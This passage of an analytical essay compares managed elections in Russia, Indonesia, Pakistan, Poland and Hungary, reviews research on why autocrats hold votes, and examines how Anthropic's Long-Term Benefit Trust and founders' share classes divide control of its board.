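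The next big test was the Duma election of 18–20 September 2026, the first since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The electoral commission registered the list of Yabloko, a small liberal party that had won 1.34% in 2021 and was the only one openly campaigning against the war. Interest in the party surged. About two weeks later, on 10 August, the Supreme Court removed its list. *Russia’s first parliamentary election since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine begins tomorrow* (2026), published by Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, called the court's grounds absurd. Sources close to the Kremlin told Meduza that officials had registered Yabloko as an experiment and ended it when they saw the polling. Without Yabloko, no division of the party-list seats could have expressed opposition to the war.

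United Russia won 349 of the 450 seats in Russia's new State Duma, up from 324 in 2021, and the Communists came second with 37. Official turnout was 59.8%, according to Meduza's *United Russia won 349 of 450 seats in Russia’s new State Duma* (2026). United Russia officially received 58% of the party-list vote, but two independent news organisations estimated its genuine share at 34–35%.

Analysts have estimated ballot stuffing with a method that the physicist Sergey Shpilkin developed. It assumes that in an honest election a party's share should be much the same at polling stations with high and low turnout. Stuffing a ballot box raises both the turnout and the favoured party's share, so on a graph the honest stations form a cluster and the others spread away from it towards higher turnout and a higher share. The analyst takes the party's share in the cluster and treats its extra votes elsewhere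 as suspicious. For example, if 100 people vote and 35 support the party, someone would have to add about 55 ballots to lift its share to 58%. Around 61% of the party's 90 votes would then be false. *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated* (Khairutdinov, 2026) reports a similar proportion from the actual returns, with about 18.4 million of the party's 30 million paper votes classed as suspicious.

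Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026) sets out the estimate's limits. The method needs many honest stations and cannot detect an official who moves votes from one party to another or invents a whole result. Khairutdinov also had to leave out Moscow, where about 80% of votes were electronic and the authorities published no results by polling station. Employers who pressure their staff to vote could produce a similar pattern without any false ballots, and the Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026) describes many reports of such pressure. But the evidence for large-scale manipulation is strong. An analysis of about 85% of polling stations in Meduza's *Proof that Russia’s 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) shows a much smaller cloud and a much denser tail than in 2021. United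 Russia's share within the cloud had risen only from about 30% to about 35%.

Fraud may have mattered less than the electoral rules to United Russia's control of the Duma. On its official share, the party would have received about 139 of the 225 list seats, which implies that it won about 210 of the 225 districts. With 35% of the list vote, it would have received roughly 87 list seats. Adding the same 210 districts gives almost 300 seats, and a majority needs 226. The district results were probably inflated as well, so an honest count would have given it fewer seats. Still, a party with 35% support can win most districts if several opponents split the remaining vote, and the government had already kept its most troublesome opponent off the ballot.

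Russia's system has not ended, and its elections have not removed Putin or stopped the war. But Rogov argues that the bad election result and the protests of 2011 pushed Putin towards much harsher controls on the opposition, observers and the media.

### The tools they shared

Five methods recur across these cases, though no government relied on all of them equally.

| Tool | Sukarno | Suharto | Ayub Khan | Piłsudski and his followers | Putin |
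|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening candidates | No elections to screen | Government vetted candidates | Barred many politicians until the end of 1966 | District assemblies chose candidates from 1935 | Courts and officials remove candidates |
| Appointing part of the chamber | All of parliament | Up to 100 seats in parliament and most of the assembly | Officials sat on the higher councils | A third of the Senate from 1935 | Not in the Duma |
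| Licensing opponents | Some parties banned, others kept | Two parties from 1973 | Parties legal again from 1962 | Most parties legal | Registered parties only |
| Controlling information | Closed newspapers | State or family control of television | Took over critical newspapers | Confiscated some newspaper issues | Blocks independent media |
| Changing rules after a bad result | Replaced parliament in 1960 | Tighter campaign rules in 1997 | No clear case | New constitution and election law in 1935 | District seats restored after 2011 |

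Screening removes some candidates and discourages other people from standing. The Insider's *At least 36 Russian opposition candidates have been forced out* (2026) reports a count of district candidates who left the 2026 races under apparent political pressure, more than half of them from Yabloko. The count omits people who decided not to run. Russian Election Monitor found that the number of candidates in Duma districts had fallen by 25% since 2021 and that the number nominating themselves had more than halved. Every party that would have needed to collect signatures to get on the ballot stayed out. Anticipated reaction can therefore weaken a vote as well as strengthen it, when the challengers are the ones who give way in advance.

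Licensed opposition parties have to be weak, but a government may also have to help them survive. In 1997 Indonesia's PDI needed 11 seats to fill its places on parliamentary committees, and with 90% of the vote counted in North Sumatra it was on course for only ten. The party had less than 6% of the vote in that province but was credited with more than 60% of the last 100,000 ballots, which gave it the eleventh seat.

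Something similar seems to have happened in Russia in 2026. A Just Russia, one of the tolerated parties, was close to the 5% of the list vote that it needed to enter the Duma. An election expert pointed out in Meduza's *‘One phone call, and they rewrote the number’* (2026) that the electoral commission's website added 67,330 votes for the party in a single hour of the count. That implied an average of 14.5% at the stations concerned. The party finished with about 5.1%. Fraud on behalf of United Russia had probably pushed its share down to near the threshold, because every false ballot for one party lowers the percentage of all the others. If United Russia's true share was 35%, A Just Russia's was nearer 8%, and it would have entered the Duma without help.

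Governments controlled information about the count as well as the campaign. Party witnesses in Indonesia could in principle watch the voting, but many could not get permits, and few villagers dared to declare that they belonged to an opposition party. Afterwards, officials pressed the losing parties to sign declarations accepting the result. Several weeks before the vote, one subdistrict in Bengkulu already had a completed declaration showing a huge Golkar victory, though the government said it was a practice form.

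Such control can also leave the ruler poorly informed. Local officials who must deliver a high number have an incentive to report one even if it is false, and people who fear punishment may not tell a pollster what they think. The Russian authorities apparently expected Yabloko to remain marginal when they registered it, and realized their mistake only after the campaign began.

Rule changes are often the hardest of these tools to condemn, because the new rule may be respectable. Many democracies elect some members by district and others from party lists, as Russia did from 1993 to 2003. Russia dropped the districts for the elections of 2007 and 2011, then restored them for 2016 and lowered the threshold for parties to win list seats to 5%, as Baltic Worlds describes. The lower threshold could even help small parties. But the change is suspect because the Kremlin restored the districts after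 list voting had nearly cost United Russia its majority.

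## What managed elections change, and for whom

Putin's government rewrote the electoral rules after the 2011 Duma election, and Suharto's government made more effort to contain political Islam after Indonesia's 1977 election. Both rulers stayed in power, but these changes count against Wolin's claim that elections in a managed democracy leave the state's policies, motives and goals as they were. Political scientists have studied such elections intensively for about twenty years and have often concluded that the votes have real effects, though seldom on who rules.

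### Why rulers hold votes they expect to win

More than 80% of authoritarian governments hold elections for a legislature or an executive. *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections* (Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen, 2024) sorts the usual explanations for these elections into five groups. A ruler learns from an election which regions are discontented and which local officials are failing. A landslide may also persuade possible rivals that a challenge is hopeless. Elites can use elections to share power, settling who gets which post without a coup. Elections help to co-opt opponents, because a politician with a seat and some influence has something to lose. Finally, a ruler in decline can leave peacefully after losing an election instead of waiting for a revolution.

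These explanations are hard to combine because they make different assumptions about what the ruler knows. Work on signalling usually assumes he knows he is strong, while work on power-sharing usually assumes he knows he is weak. Leventoğlu and colleagues assume only that an election reveals something about his popularity, and try to derive the five functions from that assumption.

Their model has three actors: a ruler, the elites he needs to run the country, and the citizens. The elites can attempt a coup and the citizens can revolt. Their chances depend on the ruler's strength and popularity. His strength is his ability to coerce people, which only he knows. His popularity is how satisfied the citizens are, which not even the ruler knows at the start, because the information is scattered among millions of people. A fair election reveals his popularity to everyone. If he falsifies the result,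 he still learns how popular he is, but the public may not.

The ruler then offers the elites and the citizens a share of what the state has to give. If holding all power is worth 1, the citizens will stay quiet for a share that satisfies:

citizens' share ≥ P(revolt succeeds) − cost of revolting

If the right-hand side is negative, he can offer them nothing. The elites have a similar price for not attempting a coup.

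An invented example that leaves out the elites shows why a ruler might avoid a vote. A revolt would succeed with probability 0.2 if the citizens are content and 0.6 if they are not, and everyone believes there is a 75% chance they are content. Without an election, a revolt therefore has a 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of success. If revolting costs the citizens 0.3, they gain nothing from it on average, and the ruler can keep everything. After an election reveals whether they are content, content citizens still get nothing, but discontented ones know that a revolt is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 to them, and the ruler has to match that. He is better off leaving people unsure. If revolting costs only 0.1, this advantage disappears, because the citizens get 0.2 on average with or without an election.

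The model's predictions depend on what people generally believe about the ruler, which may be wrong.

| What people believe | Does he hold a vote? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and popular | Not if revolting against a popular ruler would be a losing bet; otherwise he is indifferent | His popularity, if he holds one |
| Strong but unpopular | Yes; if he loses, a strong ruler claims victory, while a weak one offers more or leaves | Usually very little, because most rulers appear to win |
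| Weak but popular | Only if he is in fact strong | His strength, and his popularity if he holds one |
| Weak and unpopular | No | His strength, from how little he offers |

The authors' example of a ruler whom people believe to be strong and popular is the sultan of Brunei. He has ruled under a state of emergency since a failed revolt in 1962, and neither he nor the legislature he appoints has faced an election in that time. The authors think most authoritarian governments that hold elections belong in the second row, where a strong ruler learns that he has lost the election but announces that he won.

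Gathering information is therefore the basic function in this account, and several of the others follow from it. Elites can bargain more safely behind closed doors than in an election, but the ruler can use election results to judge how much he needs to offer them. He could also resign at any time, and a lost vote only shows a weak ruler that he probably should.

Leventoğlu and colleagues also reject the view that rulers cheat to look invincible, which they associate with the political scientist Alberto Simpser. They object that rulers who cheat try to hide it, and that a ruler who wins by fraud looks the same as a popular one. The objection applies better to secret ballot-stuffing than to the open pressure on voters in Suharto's Indonesia, which people were probably meant to notice.

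The paper's country cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Beliefs about a ruler are also easy to classify after the event. According to one passage, Mexicans had come to see their ruling party as strong but possibly unpopular before it gave up power in 2000. According to another, they still thought it was strong and popular when it gave up power. The model also leaves out manipulation before polling day. A government that removes a party from the ballot, as Russia's did with Yabloko, learns less about how many people would have voted for that party. The model may not carry over to companies, because every bargain in it depends on the threat of a revolt or a coup.

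### Spending after a bad result

Singapore is the closest example of a ruling party treating an election as information. The People's Action Party has governed since independence in 1965 and has won every general election, without widespread fraud. In 2011 its share of the vote fell to about 60%, the lowest since independence. The party responded with reforms, and in 2015 its share recovered to 69.9%. Leventoğlu and colleagues credit the reforms for the recovery, but the 2015 election also came a few months after the death of Lee Kuan Yew, the country's first prime minister, and a few weeks after the fiftieth anniversary of independence. The reforms are better evidence than the recovery that the party treated the vote as information, because they suggest that the 2011 result changed what the government did.

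In *Elections, information, and policy responsiveness in autocratic regimes*, Miller (2015) looked for the same pattern across many countries. After ruling parties suffered electoral setbacks, their governments spent more on education and social welfare and less on the military. He found no such effect in the run-up to elections, in response to violent opposition, or in countries rich in natural resources. In *Why Elections in Autocratic Countries Have Upsides as Well as Imperfections*, a summary for policymakers, he attributes the last exception to the ability of rulers with oil money to defuse discontent by paying off individuals.

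Miller found that spending rose after elections, whereas it should rise beforehand if governments were simply buying votes. The spending also depended on the result, so a better result for the ruling party would have meant a different budget. By the counterfactual test, such a vote partly steers policy, even when it is unlikely to remove anyone from office. Miller had earlier set out the reasoning in *Electoral authoritarianism and democracy* (2013), using a formal model in which a dictator who doesn't know what citizens want can use elections to find out and adjust policy accordingly.

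There are at least two reasons for caution. A recession can reduce a ruling party's vote and increase the need for welfare, so it may explain both the election result and the spending. The comparison can also use only the results that governments publish. If a ruler loses badly but announces a landslide, the data will show no setback, whatever he does with the budget. The pattern may therefore hold best for governments that are secure or honest enough to admit a disappointing result.

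People who will never choose their ruler can still benefit greatly from schools and clinics. In *Electoral authoritarianism and human development*, Miller (2015) found better health and literacy in autocracies that hold multiparty elections than in those that don't. He estimates that a country with a long history of such elections should have about a third fewer infant deaths and an additional 10–25% of its population able to read. To separate cause from effect, he used an instrumental variable, something that makes elections more likely but should affect development in no other way. The estimates depend on that assumption, and because they compare countries with and without elections, they can't show that any particular election result changed anything.

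### East German petitions

East German elections offered voters a single list of candidates, and officially reported support was usually close to 99%. No possible result would have changed policy. Lueders (2021), in *Electoral Responsiveness in Closed Autocracies*, nevertheless found that the government responded better to citizens' petitions for help as these elections approached. Replies came up to 31% faster, and petitions were 64% more likely to succeed.

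The second figure is a relative increase, so if 25% of petitions normally succeeded, about 41% would succeed before an election. At the largest estimated effect, a reply that normally took 30 days would take about 21. Officials may have granted some favours early that they would have granted later anyway. If so, petitioners gained less in total than these figures imply.

Lueders's explanation is that the government wanted to look competent when elections made it vulnerable. A vote that only ratified policy could therefore still affect petitioners, simply because officials worked to its date. Someone who asked for a flat in the right month could benefit from the election even though their vote made no difference to it.

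But the same government also responded to complaints when no election prompted it. Hilbig, Lueders and Riaz, in *Do Autocrats Respond to Citizen Demands?*, compared regions before and after East Germany began its largest housing programme in 1971. Afterwards, the state built more in regions that sent more housing petitions. The Loop's *Why autocrats redistribute income and wealth* similarly reports that autocracies with strong ruling parties seem to redistribute money even without an electoral reason. Some of the concessions that follow elections might therefore have happened without them, since a government can learn much of what its citizens want from their petitions.

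Giving a ruler better information doesn't always help citizens, either. In *Unsurprising Protests?*, Johansen (2025) argues that autocrats learn from elections and similar institutions how large the opposition is and what it wants, which lets them tolerate bigger protests without giving way. A ruler who expected 50,000 protesters has less reason to panic when that many arrive. The same election might win voters a larger school budget and make their next demonstration less effective.

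Local elections may give citizens more, because a central government can let villagers choose an official without risking its own position. Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues argue in *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China* that villagers know much more about local officials than a distant government does, so elections improve both the choice of officials and their work. But the central government loses some control, since an elected official has no incentive to carry out unpopular orders from above. That loss of control suggests that these votes can steer local policy.

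### The danger to the ruler

Elections are also risky for the people who manage them. Knutsen, Nygård and Wig (2017), in *Autocratic Elections*, studied 259 autocratic regimes in 115 countries between 1946 and 2008. They counted a breakdown whenever the ruling group lost power, whether to democrats or to other autocrats. Only 10% of the years in their sample had an election for the country's executive, but 35% of the 199 breakdowns happened in those years. That implies a breakdown in about 18% of election years and less than 4% of other years. After allowing for income, growth, regime age and several other factors, they estimated that the risk was five times higher in an election year than five years after an election.

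Knutsen and colleagues argue that elections endanger dictators mainly by helping their opponents coordinate. Opponents often can't meet or publish, so each has to guess whether anyone else would join a protest. An election gives them all the same date and, if the government cheats, the same grievance. Officers planning a coup can also see how much public support they might have. In March 1982, the Guatemalan military government's chosen candidate won the presidential election as expected. Allegations of fraud and violent protests followed, and within weeks other officers seized power. Knutsen and colleagues concede that the army may have been divided already, so the election may not have caused the coup.

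A regime that survives the dangerous period may come out stronger. It has learned where its opponents live, given its officials practice in mobilizing people, and perhaps gained some legitimacy. In one of the study's more flexible models, this stabilizing effect outweighed the danger after about six years. The evidence for the stabilizing effect is weaker, however. A simpler test, based only on whether a regime had held an election in the previous five years, showed no clear benefit in its basic version.

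Rulers choose whether to hold elections, which makes it hard to measure both the short-term danger and the long-term benefit of holding them. A dictator who feels threatened might call an election to save himself. If he then fell, the election would look more dangerous than it was. Another might avoid elections while he felt insecure, which would make them look safer than they are. Knutsen and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by using the spread of elections in other countries, which puts pressure on a ruler to hold one whatever his own position. The short-term danger remained, but the long-term benefit was much less robust. Their method isn't perfect, since a wave of elections abroad could encourage protests directly, without any election at home. They also recoded the cases where a ruler had already agreed to leave and did not stand, and the estimated short-term effect became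 smaller but was still large.

The pattern appeared only for elections in which more than one party could legally compete. Uncontested elections showed neither the early danger nor the later benefit, although there were far fewer of them to study. This seems to conflict with Lueders's explanation, in which East German officials helped petitioners because elections were dangerous. Efforts like theirs may have prevented the danger.

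Even an uncontested vote can hurt the government that holds it if people can check the count. In May 1989, East German activists watched the counting of local election ballots in several cities and found many more votes against the official list than the government reported. The official result was 98.85% in favour. Monthly protests against the fraud continued until the regime collapsed that autumn, though the opening of Hungary's border and the lack of Soviet support probably mattered more.

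### Votes that removed their managers

Poland's Communist government designed the election of June 1989 so that it could not lose its majority in the Sejm. In talks that spring with Solidarity, the trade union it had banned in 1982, it reserved 299 of the 460 seats for itself and its allies. Opponents could compete for the other 161 seats (35%) and for all 100 seats in a new Senate.

Solidarity's candidates won all 161 seats open to them in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. Voters also crossed out the names of prominent government candidates who stood unopposed on a national list, and 33 of the 35 lost. Between the two rounds, the government changed the rules with Solidarity's agreement so that those 33 seats would be filled, and it kept its 299 seats. In July parliament elected the Communist leader, General Jaruzelski, as president, with one vote more than he needed.

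But the Communist Party itself held only 173 of the reserved seats. Two smaller parties, which had followed it for four decades, held 103. In August they changed sides, which gave Solidarity's coalition 264 seats, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki became the first non-communist prime minister in the Soviet bloc. The government had fixed how many seats each party would get, so the election could not defeat it directly. But the result showed its allies how unpopular it was, and the government had not fixed how they would vote after that. Moscow's decision not to intervene was at least as important, since the same result ten years earlier might have brought in Soviet troops.

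Leventoğlu and colleagues describe two other defeats. In 1991 Mathieu Kérékou of Benin became the first leader on the African mainland to hand over power peacefully after losing an election. In 2000 Mexico's ruling party accepted defeat after 71 years in power. By the time they lost, both had already given up much of their ability to control the outcome. A national conference had taken most of Kérékou's powers in 1990, and Mexico had made its electoral authority independent in 1996. These elections are therefore little evidence of whether a fully managed vote can remove a ruler.

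By Levitsky and Way's criteria, Hungary before the April 2026 election looks like competitive authoritarianism rather than guided democracy. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had rewritten the electoral law, and his allies controlled much of the media, but the opposition could still campaign and win. On 12 April, Tisza, a party led by the former Fidesz supporter Péter Magyar, ended sixteen years of Orbán's rule (Visegrad Insight, *Political Economy of Péter Magyar's Victory*, 2026). *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a briefing by the pro-democracy campaign network D-Hub, reports that turnout was 79% and that Tisza won 55.3% of the vote to Fidesz's 36.7%.

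The electoral rules magnified the defeat. In 2022 Fidesz won 135 of the 199 seats, or 68%, with 54% of the vote. In 2026 Tisza's 55% of the vote won it 141 seats, or 71%, which was more than the two-thirds needed to change the constitution. Rules that give the largest party a big bonus favour a ruler only while his party is the largest, and a ruler who expects to win won't change them in time. Suharto's appointed seats carried no such risk, because he kept them however people voted.

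The Hungarian election meets Wolin's standard as well as Levitsky and Way's, since the opposition won office and policy changed. Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, describes Magyar dismantling Orbán's system with its own tools during his first hundred days, forcing out loyalists as senior as the country's president. *Breaking the Spell* also lists a new agency to recover misused assets and efforts to regain €16.4 billion in frozen EU funds. It is still unclear whether Magyar will give up the concentrated power he inherited. Fidesz re-elected Orbán as its leader in June, according to Executive Digest's *Viktor Orbán reeleito presidente do Fidesz após derrota nas eleições de abril* (2026).

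### A narrower claim than Wolin's

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Wolin's. Managed votes often change secondary policy, such as school budgets or the treatment of petitions, while the ruler keeps control over who governs. A single election can therefore ratify one decision and steer another, so the word "managed" doesn't specify which decisions are out of voters' reach. Indonesians had no say over the presidency under Suharto, but a bad result for his government could still have changed how much it spent in a discontented province.

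Miller's results count against Wolin's claim about policies. They count less against his claim about motives and goals, because a ruler who builds schools after doing badly in an election may be doing it to stay in power. Wolin could fairly call that management, but the schools would still matter to the children in them and to anyone deciding whether such elections are worth having.

None of this settles Wolin's argument about the United States. Knutsen and colleagues left out countries where the opposition had a fair chance of winning, and Miller and Lueders also studied autocracies. A study of how governments react to election results also can't test his point that the largest issues never come up for a vote, because it measures only the policies that changed.

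## Anthropic's trust and its founders' voting share

Anthropic's seven co-founders can outvote its other shareholders on almost any question, but they can't choose most of its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Formally, this is the reverse of Suharto's Indonesia, where the president appointed most of the assembly that chose him. It is much less clear whether the Trust would ever use its majority against the founders. The public had seen few of the rules before Anthropic prepared to list its shares in November 2026.

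### Who votes on what

Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October 2026 divides votes and profits among five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Trust | Four of the seven directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters and the other three directors, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
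| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The same matters as Class F, with 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' voting power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together hold roughly a tenth of it, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Neither those gifts nor the sale of new shares would reduce their 50.1% voting share. The group includes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the group leaves out Mann, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder.

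Anthropic tells investors that Class A holders generally can't affect the result of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote". By the counterfactual test, their votes normally only ratify what the founders have decided. But if the founders can't reach a majority on how to vote their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and the public shareholders decide the result. This can't happen when all seven founders vote yes or no, but if one abstains or leaves the group, the others could split 3–3.

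The founders' share disappears once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Until then, two of the last three founders could presumably control it.

### What the listing changed

Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, the Amodeis, and investors with preferred shares elected a third, Yasmin Razavi, as loops explains. Shareholders now elect all three in the general vote, where the founders hold most of the votes. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the Trust kept the right to elect four directors, which it has had since February 2026. The founders therefore gained power mainly from outside investors, who lost the one seat they could fill by themselves.

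Some of the largest investors have no general vote. Zinner puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, both in Class N shares. Several of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google, also have contracts that govern when the company can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Those contracts may give them influence that their shares don't, though Zinner notes that having such a contract doesn't show that a supplier has used it to pressure Anthropic.

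The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking existing shareholders to approve the new structure. The founders had no extra votes at that stage and probably could not have carried the proposal alone, so a refusal might have stopped it. If so, this was a steering vote, and its result meant that most of the same shareholders' later votes would only ratify policy. But investors who were eager for the listing may not have felt free to refuse.

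### Who could end the Trust's power

The Trust's board majority is worth less if someone else can abolish it. The lawyers who designed the Trust wrote that a supermajority of stockholders, meaning some proportion above half, could amend it as a "failsafe" against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, quoted this passage as a reason to doubt that the Trust had real power. How much the failsafe weakens the Trust depends on the size of the supermajority. Stockholders could hardly ever use it if it required 95%, but at 55% the Trust would survive only as long as investors were happy with it.

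Some of the older terms have since become public. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries, records that under an earlier charter one way to change the Trust required 85% of the voting power. In the charter of September 2026, loops found no provision that let shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special share into an ordinary one required supermajorities of several share classes and the Trust's own consent. loops concluded that any failsafe must be in the trust agreement, a separate document that was still secret.

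After a close reading of the October filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' shares fit his reading, because the filing's cover page says they carry a vote on "certain limited matters", and a change to the Trust's powers could obviously be one of them. Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. But the employees' vote could also be one of several approvals that such a change needs. Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure requires substantial agreement from a variety of parties. Mowshowitz may well be right, but the description of the share classes doesn't establish that the founders and employees are enough.

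If he is right, the Trust's survival in a dispute would depend on the staff. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive when the board dismissed him in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same, since they work for the founders and many own stock. But Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. Those employees might be unusually reluctant to help abolish the company's main safeguard.

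The listing also changed what investors could do. In May 2026 the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, described the failsafe as a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors dismiss the trustees. If the failsafe now counts general votes, investors can't use it without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote. Under an 85% threshold, the founders would also need about 70% of the Class A votes (34.9 of the 49.9 points). The Trust would then be safer from investors than before, but more dependent on the founders, whom it is most likely to have to restrain.

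Four days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Bilanz, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Anthropic has since filed its private-company charter and explained in the prospectus how trustees appoint one another and how the founders' share works. These disclosures answer part of the early critique, but the most important documents for answering the rest were not public in early October. The trust agreement should show who can dissolve the Trust. A voting agreement, to which the Trust is apparently a party, could oblige it to choose directors in a particular way, as loops notes.

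### Choosing the trustees

A majority of the trustees appoints each new trustee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit, so management has no formal power to reject a candidate or to remove a trustee by letting a term expire. The Trust does much better than the assemblies of Sukarno and Suharto on the first of the five checks, which is who chooses the voters.

Management learns of new trustees in advance, because the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing one. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts controlled companies. Anthropic counts as one because of the Trust's power over its board, so Amodei is allowed to serve. She can't veto the trustees' choice, but trustees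 who want to avoid a quarrel may prefer a candidate she would welcome.

The founders also helped select the first trustees, and their influence could last because people tend to appoint successors who think as they do. But it may not last. The assembly Sukarno appointed removed him after the army had purged it. Anthropic's founders gave up the formal right to choose trustees, so their influence over the group could fade even without a similar takeover.

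Trustees can also leave to work for the company they oversee. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined the Trust. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that he left the Trust in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing in Kahn's report suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But Anthropic presents the trustees as financially disinterested because they hold no equity, and that rule doesn't address a trustee's hope of a senior post at the company. A ban on joining the company for, say, two years after leaving the Trust would deal with this more directly.

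Four of the Trust's five seats were occupied when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The description seems fair, since none of the four made their name in AI safety, though Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees.

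### What the Trust can decide

Anthropic (2026), announcing Bernanke's appointment, said that the Trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". According to Popular AI, however, Anthropic's registration statement explicitly states that neither the Trust nor the trustees have any authority over daily management or setting strategy. They can advise executives and can choose and remove the directors who oversee them. The Wall Street Journal's article says that the Trust can block important decisions, but it would ordinarily have to do so through the directors it chooses.

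Those directors can stop only what they know about. The company must notify the Trust before taking certain actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a majority of the company's shares. The notice gives the trustees time to speak to their directors. It would be more useful if it also covered training or releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who commented on the first trustees, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide on such a release. If management can decide alone, the Trust's majority may never get to vote. Of the five checks, the arrangement is probably weakest on agenda control.

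The board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. By loops's account, the Trust elected both, so whatever the committee examines goes first to the Trust's directors and not to the founders. But both directors, like the trustees, must rely on other people to judge whether an AI model is safe, as the uninformed approver does in Ali and colleagues' model. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and their findings could help if the directors and trustees see them before management has acted.

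The Trust's choice of directors is binding, but its advice is not. It is less clear who could act against trustees who neglected their duties. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue the trustees. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the Trust is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The trust agreement instead lets the company enforce its terms, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of the stock for long enough. It gives no such right to people who are worried about AI but own no shares. If the trustees became too friendly with management, the company would have little reason to sue them.

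### An empty seat

Anthropic's Trust lost its board majority through a resignation in May 2026, much as in the invented example of the seven-seat board. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors the Trust had elected, stepped down, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors the Trust had elected and three it had not. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could therefore win a vote with the support of only his sister and Razavi. If the seat had been filled, he would also have needed the support of a director the Trust had elected.

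Anthropic had announced Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April, so the Trust apparently had four directors in office for less than seven weeks before Kreps left. Filling the seat was the Trust's job, so the founders didn't cause the long vacancy. The Trust was itself short of people, with only three trustees in the weeks before Stubbs joined, while Anthropic was preparing to give the founders their special share.

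The trustees would probably have hurried if they had expected a close vote on the board. They may have seen no dispute coming, or trusted Razavi to side with their directors if one arose. Loops doesn't mention any tied votes, so the vacancy may have made no difference to policy, but it shows how casually a body can treat a majority it has never had to use.

The Trust's majority may also be less secure than it looks, even when every seat is full. Zinner notes that filling one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. If the founders or their allies could withhold that approval, the Trust could freely choose only three of the seven directors.

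### Too weak or too strong

The main argument for the Trust is that it limits the founders' power. Even if they and every public shareholder voted together, they could not elect any of the Trust's four directors. Those directors could dismiss the chief executive, and the founders could not simply use their 50.1% to replace them with people who would bring him back. Unless Mowshowitz is right about the founders and employees, Dario Amodei cannot dismiss a body that rejects his budget, as Sukarno could.

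The arrangement also protects decisions from investors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit at "key junctures" where a decision would have consequences far beyond the company. Directors chosen by investors would find it hard to give up billions of dollars in revenue at such a moment, whereas the Trust's directors are chosen by people who wouldn't lose that money.

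The Trust's share never expires, while the founders' share will disappear when enough of them have gone. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. The board will also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. Even if the Trust's share went to someone who didn't care about the mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit, though few people could sue to enforce them.

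Fried and Reiter accept that such bodies may do too little, which is the usual criticism, but they are at least as worried that the trustees could do too much. They call such people "self-appointed mission guardians", who answer to nobody else. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the company's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. After a legal and political fight, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed in 2022 to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. The board's decision had cost Unilever's investors a great deal of money and led to the opposite of what the directors wanted.

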